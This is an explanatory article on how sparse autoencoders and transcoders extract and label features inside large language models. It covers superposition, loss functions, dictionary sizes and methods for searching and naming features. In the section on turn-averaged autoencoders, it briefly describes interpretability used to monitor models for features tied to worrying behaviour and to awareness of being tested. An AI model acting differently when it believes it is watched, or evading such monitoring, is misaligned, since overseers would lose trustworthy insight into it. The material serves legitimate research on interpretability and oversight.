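# The Range of Concepts Found as Features Inside Large Language Models, and How They Were Found

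## What a feature is and what the question asks

A large language model predicts text, and each step between its input and its prediction is a long list of numbers. Training set these numbers, and nobody chose what they should mean. Since 2023 researchers have used dictionary learning, a group of mathematical techniques, to split such lists into simpler parts called features. Many features seem to match something a person could name. One is active on text in Arabic script. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported others in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that are active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or on errors in computer code. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

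The range of these concepts depends a good deal on what counts as evidence, and judging that requires some background on what the numbers are.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Even a single letter from another alphabet can take more than one token. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Arabic letter ث was two tokens, neither of which was a letter.

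The model gives each token a starting list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and passes the list up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part fetches information from earlier tokens. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list instead of replacing it, so after layer L the list is a running sum:

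h_L = h_0 + (attention + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention + MLP output of layer L)

where h_0 is the starting list. This sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

The list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers also use "activation" for how strongly a single feature is present there. Halfway through the model's layers, the activation at the word "bridge" can encode much more than the word itself, such as which bridge the text is about or what language the sentence is in.

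### A concept as a direction

Two numbers make a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. An activation is the same kind of arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further an activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To measure this, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Concepts combine by addition:

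h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a direction and each α says how much of it is there.

The classic illustration comes from older systems that assigned each word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Such arithmetic is less reliable than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of these lists solved 75% of such analogies in its original test and under 30% in a larger one.

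Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version looks false because at least two language models represent the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a circle needs two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support, but each concept has to be tested separately, since a good result for gender is little evidence about sarcasm. The results also depend on how the researcher describes the concept. In a small model trained on games of Othello, a linear test for "black piece or white piece" was right only 62% to 75% of the time, while the same test for "my piece or your piece" was right 99% of the time. A researcher who tried only the first test would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

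### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The obvious place to look for concepts is in single neurons, meaning the individual numbers inside an MLP. Each number passes separately through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training. Nothing similar favors individual numbers in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing its outputs.

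Some neurons were readable, but many others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model studied by Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered a reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On a sheet of paper, only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, and in n dimensions only n can. But if the angles can be slightly off, the number of arrows that fit grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically differ from a right angle by about half a degree. A model could therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis is that models do this. Storing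 concepts this way causes interference, meaning that when one is present, others register faintly. Interference is low when concepts are sparse (each is absent most of the time), because few are then present at once.

One demonstration used a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, as arrows at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

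The pentagon fits five arrows into two dimensions, so they are far from perpendicular and the interference between features is easy to see. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. It registers as about −0.81 on the other two arrows, but a function that zeroes negative values removes this. If the horizontal coordinate were a neuron, it would look polysemantic, because it changes for at least four of the five features.

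*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of stored features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when later computation must also read each feature out linearly.

Whether real language models work this way is less certain. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which are an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation for them. Bricken and colleagues worked out a case where a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text has four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on in both A and B, the model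 always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that is on in both contexts.

There is some direct evidence that dense mixing can happen. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed to keep most neurons off at any moment, which makes them readable. It also describes a conventional copy of the model's MLPs, in which all neurons may be active. Each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the readable ones. This evidence comes from a controlled case in a purpose-built model, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether neurons are unreadable is also now in dispute. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main job.

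### Features are not yet concepts

If concepts lie along directions that match no neuron, researchers need a way to find those directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few items from a very large set. The set is called a dictionary, and each item in it is a feature.

An autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts to find. Each feature has a serial number and a record of the text on which it is active. A person or another language model reads that text and labels the feature with a concept, meaning something a person can name, such as "Arabic script". The label is a guess, and it can be wrong, too broad, or right only for the examples on which the feature is most active.

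Papers often blur the distinction between features and concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" (any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron) and leaned towards the last without committing to it. Templeton and colleagues use the word both for meaningful concepts and for the units of their autoencoder. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on its expression, so a learned direction with no concept attached does not count as a feature. It is safer to use "feature" only for what the tool has learned. Otherwise a count of features can be mistaken for a count of concepts, when an autoencoder with a million slots can have up to a million features regardless of how many concepts the model represents.

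### What would count as an answer

One question is whether a single feature responds to the same concept in English, Chinese and Arabic. The evidence would be a feature that is active on translations of the same passage and inactive on other passages in those languages. Shared spelling can also produce this pattern. For example, the Arabic script feature responds to the alphabet that Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. Language pairs with no tokens in common are therefore a much better test.

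A feature that represents a thing in both text and images has to be active on a description of the thing and on a picture of it, and inactive on pictures of similar things. A photograph of a sign with the thing's name on it would be a poor test, because the feature may be responding to the written name.

A text can be an instance of a concept, as a sarcastic remark is of sarcasm, or it can discuss the concept, as an essay on irony does. The essay will probably contain the word "sarcasm" and the remark almost certainly won't, so a feature that is active only on the essay may be responding to vocabulary. Evidence that a feature represents the concept requires activity on both kinds of text, preferably in examples that share no telltale words.

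Each of these tests involves both specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Most published illustrations show the examples that activate the feature most strongly, which are evidence only of specificity at high activations. Measuring sensitivity requires collecting cases of the concept and counting how often the feature is inactive.

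Finding one multilingual feature shows that such features exist, but not how common they are, and neither do a hundred hand-picked examples. Estimating how common they are requires a random sample of features. Even that gives their share of the dictionary's features, not of the model's concepts, because the dictionary may have missed some concepts. Estimating their share of the model's concepts would require starting with a list of concepts and checking how many have a feature.

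The last question is whether the model uses the feature, since a direction can track a concept reliably even if later layers don't use it. Researchers test this by clamping, or steering, which means forcing the feature to a chosen value while the model runs and seeing what changes in its output. If turning up a feature labelled "Arabic script" makes Arabic letters more likely, that supports the label in a way that reading examples cannot.

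### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran several of these checks on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, which is about the simplest that still has an MLP. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

The Arabic script feature shows how the tests work. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Specificity rose with activation. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. Sensitivity was less consistent, because the feature missed the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), which activated a different feature. Removing the feature made Arabic text harder for the model to predict, and clamping it at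 its maximum after the string "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" made the model continue in Arabic script. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The stated reason for choosing this example, along with features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), is that they are easy to check by computer.

To assess the typical feature, one author scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples included weak activations as well as strong ones. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater could not form a guess. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The sample is small and the only rater was a member of the team, but the gap is very large.

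They also checked whether the features came from the text alone. When they randomly shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, most of the interpretable features were for single tokens, so the richer features in the trained model evidently came from training.

Most of the features were shallow. One was active on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the odds of nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary had over a hundred features for "the" in different settings. Features for Australia and Canada predicted a place name where the grammar called for one. Features for people covered only a name and the words likely to follow it, and none resembled the emotion neurons that earlier researchers had reported in a model of images and text. Perhaps the subtlest feature was active mainly on base64 data that encoded plain text, a distinction nobody had thought to look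 for.

The most obvious worry about applying the method to a large model was the amount of compute it would need. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, trained on a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. To learn rare concepts, it might also need a large part of the model's own training text, and training it could take more compute than training the model. They were still optimistic and regarded this as an engineering problem.

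The other doubt was about the model, which had only one layer. Features in such a model act almost directly on the output, which makes them more likely to be linear, and the paper acknowledged that its results might carry over less well to deeper models for that reason. The study also could not show whether its features were shallow because the model was, or because an autoencoder finds little else. Separating those explanations required trying the method on a model capable of abstraction.

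## How features are extracted from a large model

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on their large commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The encoder in a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a very long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The formulas below are the ones that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, with simpler symbols. They first multiplied all the activations by a constant so that the average squared length was D, the number of entries in each activation. If x is one of these activations, the encoder computes the strength of feature i as

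f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

where w_i is a list of D numbers specific to feature i, the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and b_i is a single number, the bias. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

In the decoder, each feature has a direction d_i, which is also a list of D numbers. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths:

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

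Here x̂ is the reconstruction, F is the number of features in the dictionary, and c is a list of D numbers that is the same for every activation. Apart from c, x̂ is the same sum of directions as in the linear representation hypothesis. The researcher chooses F, and training determines w_i, b_i, d_i and c.

The bias reduces interference between features. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon network, a feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 on every feature removes both false readings. It also cuts the true reading to 0.69, but the decoder can make up for that with a longer direction. At strength 2, however, the neighbours register as 0.62, and the bias removes only half of that.

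Training minimises the following loss:

L = average over all x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x)‖d_1‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖) ]

The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, which is meaningful only for activations scaled as theirs were.

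The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction. Without that factor, the autoencoder could cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues report f_i(x)‖d_i‖, rather than f_i(x) alone, as the feature's activation.

### A toy case

Suppose an activation has two entries, (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly, using strengths of 1.2 and 1.6. Both directions have length 1, so the penalty (before multiplying by λ) is the sum of the strengths, 2.8. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, can rebuild the activation exactly with that one feature at strength 2.0, so the penalty is 2.0. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.

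Any exact reconstruction of this activation has a penalty of at least 2.0, because the penalty is the total length of the pieces and the shortest route from the origin to a point is a straight line. The penalty for rebuilding any activation would therefore be lowest if that activation had a feature of its own. The limited size of the dictionary prevents this, so a direction gets a feature only if it is useful for many activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly with one feature each and contains no structure.

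The toy case also shows a risk in reading features as the model's own concepts. Suppose the horizontal axis stood for "French" and the vertical axis for "legal text", and the training data often contained both in these proportions. The autoencoder might then learn a single feature for French legal text even if the model represents the two separately. This kind of merging happens in toy models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a set of dictionaries from Google, lists whether it also happens in large models as an open problem.

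The penalty also distorts feature strengths. With λ = 0.4, lowering the single feature's strength from 2.0 to 1.8 adds 0.04 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.08, so training settles on 1.8 and the reconstruction is too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their dictionaries, regardless of size.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

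Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were then using. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also expected abstract features to be most common in the middle of the model.

The other reason was a problem they call cross-layer superposition. A model may compute a feature across several layers, each of which supplies only part of it. An autoencoder trained on one MLP would capture only that layer's part. Training on the residual stream helps because it adds together the parts from all earlier layers, but it still misses whatever later layers contribute.

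The training data was text similar to some of the text the model itself was trained on. It contained no images and no transcripts in the "Human" and "Assistant" format of Claude's conversations. Any feature that responds to a picture must have been learned from text, and the training could easily have missed concepts the model uses mainly in conversation with a user.

They trained three dictionaries of different sizes. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. For the largest dictionary, that is fewer than one in 100,000 of its features. Many features were dead, which they defined as inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

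| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 34 million features, 32 times as many as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live features. The 34 million figure therefore overstates how many features the autoencoder uses.

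The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. Searching through the features cannot reveal what that missing part encodes.

The team used scaling laws, which are trends fitted to smaller runs, to choose the number of features in the dictionary and the length of training. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, a larger dictionary means fewer steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same fraction. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary and extrapolated to choose the learning rate.

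A low loss is only indirect evidence of a good dictionary. In the team's experience, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but the team had no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Compute also remained a concern, as it had been in the one-layer study. Training a dictionary on one layer of a commercial model was feasible, but Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

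These results are from May 2024. The version of the paper that appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 has the same text, dated May 21, 2024.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens and dropped the sparsity penalty. Their encoder computes a reading for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

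f(x) = TopK(W(x − c))

The rows of the table W are the lists w_i, and c is the constant the decoder adds back. The loss is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

In the pentagon example with k = 1, TopK keeps the true reading at its full strength of 1 and removes the false ones. Nothing pushes strengths towards zero, so there is no shrinkage. The researcher also sets the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. In tests on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, TopK rebuilt activations more accurately than the penalty method at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or the key word in a difficult argument.

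Gao and colleagues also ended up with a much smaller share of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their autoencoders died. To prevent this, they started the encoder's lists as copies of the decoder's directions and added a term to the loss that trained dead features to rebuild whatever the live ones had missed. In their dictionary of 16 million features, 7% were dead, leaving roughly 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's largest dictionary had.

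The two dictionaries are hard to compare in other respects. OpenAI used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, which was late enough to contain many features. The team hoped it was also early enough that those features would not mostly concern the next token. Each training text was only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A concept that becomes clear only over several pages is unlikely to appear in such a dictionary.

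One way to measure what a dictionary misses is to replace the model's activations with their reconstructions and test how well the model still predicts text. With reconstructions from the 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This implies that the dictionary leaves out a good deal that GPT-4 uses. The comparison with training compute is more informative than an older measure, on which the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The older measure assigns 0% to a model whose activations are all set to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

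The features that OpenAI hand-picked to show cover a wide range of subjects. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presents one for things, especially people, being flawed. It is active in a passage telling a parent that everyone has bad days, in a complaint that churches have become warped, and in a defence of a software system that "has warts". The news site The Decoder lists others for price increases, algebraic rings and the logs that software prints while training a neural network, and Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* mentions one for rhetorical questions. But OpenAI also reported that many features had no clear pattern, or were sometimes active on text unrelated to their usual concept.

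In the scaling laws for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as many tokens and something like 45 times the compute. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The curves fitted much better when Gao and colleagues assumed that part of the error would never go away. They suggest this may be because activations contain structure or noise that a sparse sum of directions cannot express.

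### JumpReLU and the open dictionaries

Neither company's models were open, so outside researchers could not run new experiments on these features. Since then, several groups have published dictionaries for models that anyone can download. The broadest set is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Its autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ_i:

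JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

where z is the feature's reading, w_i · x + b_i. In the pentagon example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the false readings of 0.31 and leaves the true reading at 1, whereas the bias had lowered it to 0.69. The number of active features can also vary from token to token, which solves the problem with TopK.

The penalty is based on the number of active features instead of their total strength. That number changes in jumps, so it has no slope that the usual training method can follow to set the thresholds. McDougall and colleagues get around this by using an artificial slope near each threshold. They also penalise features that are active too often, so no feature in the dictionaries they examined is active on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that is active on nearly every token can help with reconstruction, but it rarely has a simple description.

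Gemma Scope 2 has separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of every model. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. For the chat versions of the models, the team continued training the dictionaries on real users' prompts and Gemma's own replies, a kind of data the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were not trained on.

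*Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026 by the team behind the Chinese model family Qwen, covers all layers of seven models with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features. It uses TopK, with k set to 50 or 100, and OpenAI's extra loss term. Almost all of its dictionaries have at most a negligible number of dead features. An older set, Llama Scope, applies TopK to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

These dictionaries differ greatly in how well they rebuild activations. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used all three sets in a study of translation and measured fidelity at the last token of each prompt. Fidelity here is 1 − ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a reconstruction of all zeros scores 0. Depending on the layer, the scores were

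- 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2,
- 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen-Scope,
- 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama Scope.

This scale gives lower scores than variance explained does. If activations averaged out to zero, 65% of variance explained would correspond to a fidelity of about 0.41. The scores don't show that JumpReLU is better than TopK, because the models differ and the Gemma dictionary had 262,000 features, about four times as many as the one for Qwen. On Llama, the reconstructions were so poor that Qian and Scherrer could not run one of their tests. Failing to find a concept in such a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

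### Transcoders

A feature in the residual stream indicates what information is present at one point in the model. It does not reveal whether the layer just below computed that information or merely passed it along. A transcoder is a variant that helps with this. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + a sparsity penalty

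where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. Each feature now describes a step in the computation. Its encoder list says what sets off the step, and its decoder direction says what the step adds to the residual stream. If the attention pattern is held fixed, one transcoder feature affects another by a simple multiplication, so researchers can trace how features in early layers contribute to features in later ones.

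*Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of the current Google set, found that putting transcoders into Gemma 2 2B damaged its predictions more than putting in autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs. Suggested explanations included the design of newer models' MLPs and possible errors in the code. Gemma Scope 2 reduced the error by adding a skip connection, a single table of numbers that carries the input straight to the output. This table handles whatever part of the MLP's work is a linear transformation and leaves the rest to the features.

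An ordinary transcoder covers only one layer, so it runs into cross-layer superposition again. If a model builds up one feature over five layers, five separate transcoders may each learn a version of it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace the five. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and graphed how the transcoder's features led to particular outputs. A companion paper did the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and examined, among other things, how it handles different languages.

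Training cross-layer transcoders takes considerable computing resources, because each feature needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it can write to. In an 18-layer model with the same number of features at each layer, they need 171 decoder directions for every 18 that ordinary transcoders need. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. In those models, the cross-layer transcoders produced simpler graphs, in which fewer features accounted for the same share of the influence on the output.

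Simpler graphs are not always more accurate, though. A cross-layer feature can write directly to a much later layer, while the model may take several intermediate steps to reach the same result. Both routes can give the same output, and the sparsity penalty favours the one with fewer features, so the graph could omit a concept that the model uses along the way.

Researchers are still changing these designs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) proposes a TopK rule that divides the active features between layers as needed, instead of giving each layer a fixed number. McDougall and colleagues write that they have become less interested in new kinds of autoencoder than in using existing ones on practical problems.

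### Averaging over a whole turn

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to examine conversations in which a model behaved worryingly, looking for active features such as those related to distress or to the model's awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words.

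The remedy that Anthropic reported in June 2026 is to average before extracting features. A turn is one complete message from the user or the assistant. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations of all T tokens in a turn,

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T

and train an otherwise ordinary autoencoder to rebuild x̄. Information about individual words differs from token to token and largely cancels out. Subject, tone and style persist through the turn and survive the averaging.

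A test of the turn-averaged autoencoder used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.6 million turns from real conversations. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active per turn. The average turn had about 170 tokens, so an ordinary autoencoder with the same settings, which activates features on each token, would produce more than 20,000 feature activations per turn.

In one example, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The most active features of the ordinary autoencoder were about digits and numerical reasoning. Those of the turn-averaged autoencoder included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluding digits and another for confidently stating false mathematical facts. Der and colleagues picked this example because the contrast was clear, but they also ran a broader comparison with Claude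 Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Using the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often contain distinctive words from the text.

The same model and conversations thus yield different concepts depending on the unit of text. Each autoencoder also reconstructs the other's unit of text less accurately. On single tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder has a relative squared error of 1.80, worse than the 1.00 that a reconstruction of all zeros would score, while the ordinary autoencoder scores 0.16. On averages, the turn-averaged autoencoder scores 0.10 and the ordinary one 0.36. Der and colleagues also trained a combined version, in which half of the features must reconstruct the average by themselves and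 the full set must reconstruct each token. It scored 0.12 on averages and 0.17 on single tokens, nearly matching the specialised autoencoder in both cases, but it recovered only some of the high-level features that the turn-averaged version had found.

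## How researchers search for a feature, name it and check the name

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 11.7 million live features, which would take a person 22 years to read through at one a minute without stopping. Templeton and colleagues instead searched for features they had some reason to look for. They then had to work out what each one represented, because an autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. A search can miss the relevant feature, and a name that fits the examples someone happened to read may still be wrong for the feature.

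### Searching with prompts

The main search method was to give the model a short text about a concept, pick one token and list the features that were most active there. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features in the largest dictionary were, in order, features for

1. the Golden Gate Bridge,
2. the word "bridge" in several languages,
3. words in phrases containing "Golden Gate",
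4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke",
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

All five descriptions are true of this token. The model's activation on it contains information about the structure, the word, the phrase, how bridges are named and the type of place, and the dictionary has a separate feature for each. Someone looking for a landmark feature would have found one fifth on the list. Reading the whole list is also feasible, because few features are active on any one token.

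The features at the top of the list are often less useful, because many of them respond to punctuation, grammar or particular words. To filter these out, Templeton and colleagues used several prompts about the same concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They also used negative prompts, which resemble the others but lack the concept, and discarded any feature active on those. Sometimes they had a Claude 3 model write the prompts.

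In one such search, the positive prompts asked the assistant about itself ("How do you feel?") and the negative prompt asked about the weather. The features left after filtering included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, fictional characters who realise they are fictional, and people who say they are fine without meaning it. The filter was far from perfect, since features for quotation marks and negation also remained. Negative prompts mattered even more with images, because the same few features were often active regardless of the picture.

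To find features for security flaws in code, the team fitted a linear classifier to the feature strengths from a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs. A linear classifier multiplies each strength by a weight and adds up the results, so the features with the largest weights best separate the two kinds of program. The team found a feature for unsafe code this way.

Researchers can also look for a concept's direction without a dictionary, by subtracting the model's activation on a negative prompt from its activation on a positive one. Templeton and colleagues tried this for several concepts, using the same one or two examples that had been enough to find a feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most. This gives the dictionary an advantage in quick searches, but it is little evidence of how the simpler method would do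 with hundreds of examples, and Templeton and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Searching by similarity, effect or label

One feature can also lead to others. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions, d_i and d_j, is

cos(i, j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Further away were features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further still for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye. Around a feature for immunology were clusters for particular diseases, for vaccines and for weakened immune systems, with legal and social immunity some distance away. This method can find features that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for.

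Another method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and calculates how a small change in each entry of the activation would shift the model's preference between them. This gives a list of numbers, g. For decoder directions of length 1, the estimated effect of feature i is

f_i(x) × (g · d_i)

where f_i(x) is its strength. A weak feature can rank high if its direction matters for this particular choice, as with a Los Angeles Lakers feature that was only 70th by activation on a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear, so it can be wrong.

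More recent tools search the features' labels instead of the model. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and retrieves every feature whose label is close in meaning to one of them. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a search for "fox" consistently returned features related to Fox News. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the labels.

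Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that the main bottleneck is now finding features rather than learning them. Their tool arranges feature labels on a map that users can explore from broad groups down to single features. In a dictionary of 36,864 features for the small model SmolLM2, it revealed a rare feature for dashes and list markers inside a large cluster of punctuation features. The tool places features by the wording of their labels, so a feature with a bad label ends up in the wrong place.

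### From examples to a label

To name a feature, researchers start with text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet on two public text collections and took their examples from the 20 passages on which each feature was most active. They also sampled passages at random from evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the maximum. Neither collection contained conversations in Claude's chat format, so a feature that matters mainly in chats may have been named for something else.

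In automated labelling, a language model reads passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a short description of the feature. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on each token of new text. One common score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Suppose a feature's activations on "the", "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" are 0, 2, 4 and 10. Given the label "the Golden Gate Bridge", a model might predict 0, 5, 5 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the real activations. Given the label "the word 'bridge'", it might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.93. The labels mean different things, but their scores on this phrase are almost the same. A passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would separate them, so the choice of text affects how well the scores distinguish labels.

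Labels can also have stranger faults. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT-5 mini label each SmolLM2 feature from 16 passages in which double angle brackets marked the activating token. At least three of the labels describe these brackets as part of the original text. Another label covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which strongly suggests that the feature doesn't represent a single concept.

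### How well the Claude 3 Sonnet labels fit

Templeton and colleagues checked the specificity of four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature, weak and strong, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label fitted the text:

- 0 if the label was irrelevant,
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or related to a different part of the passage,
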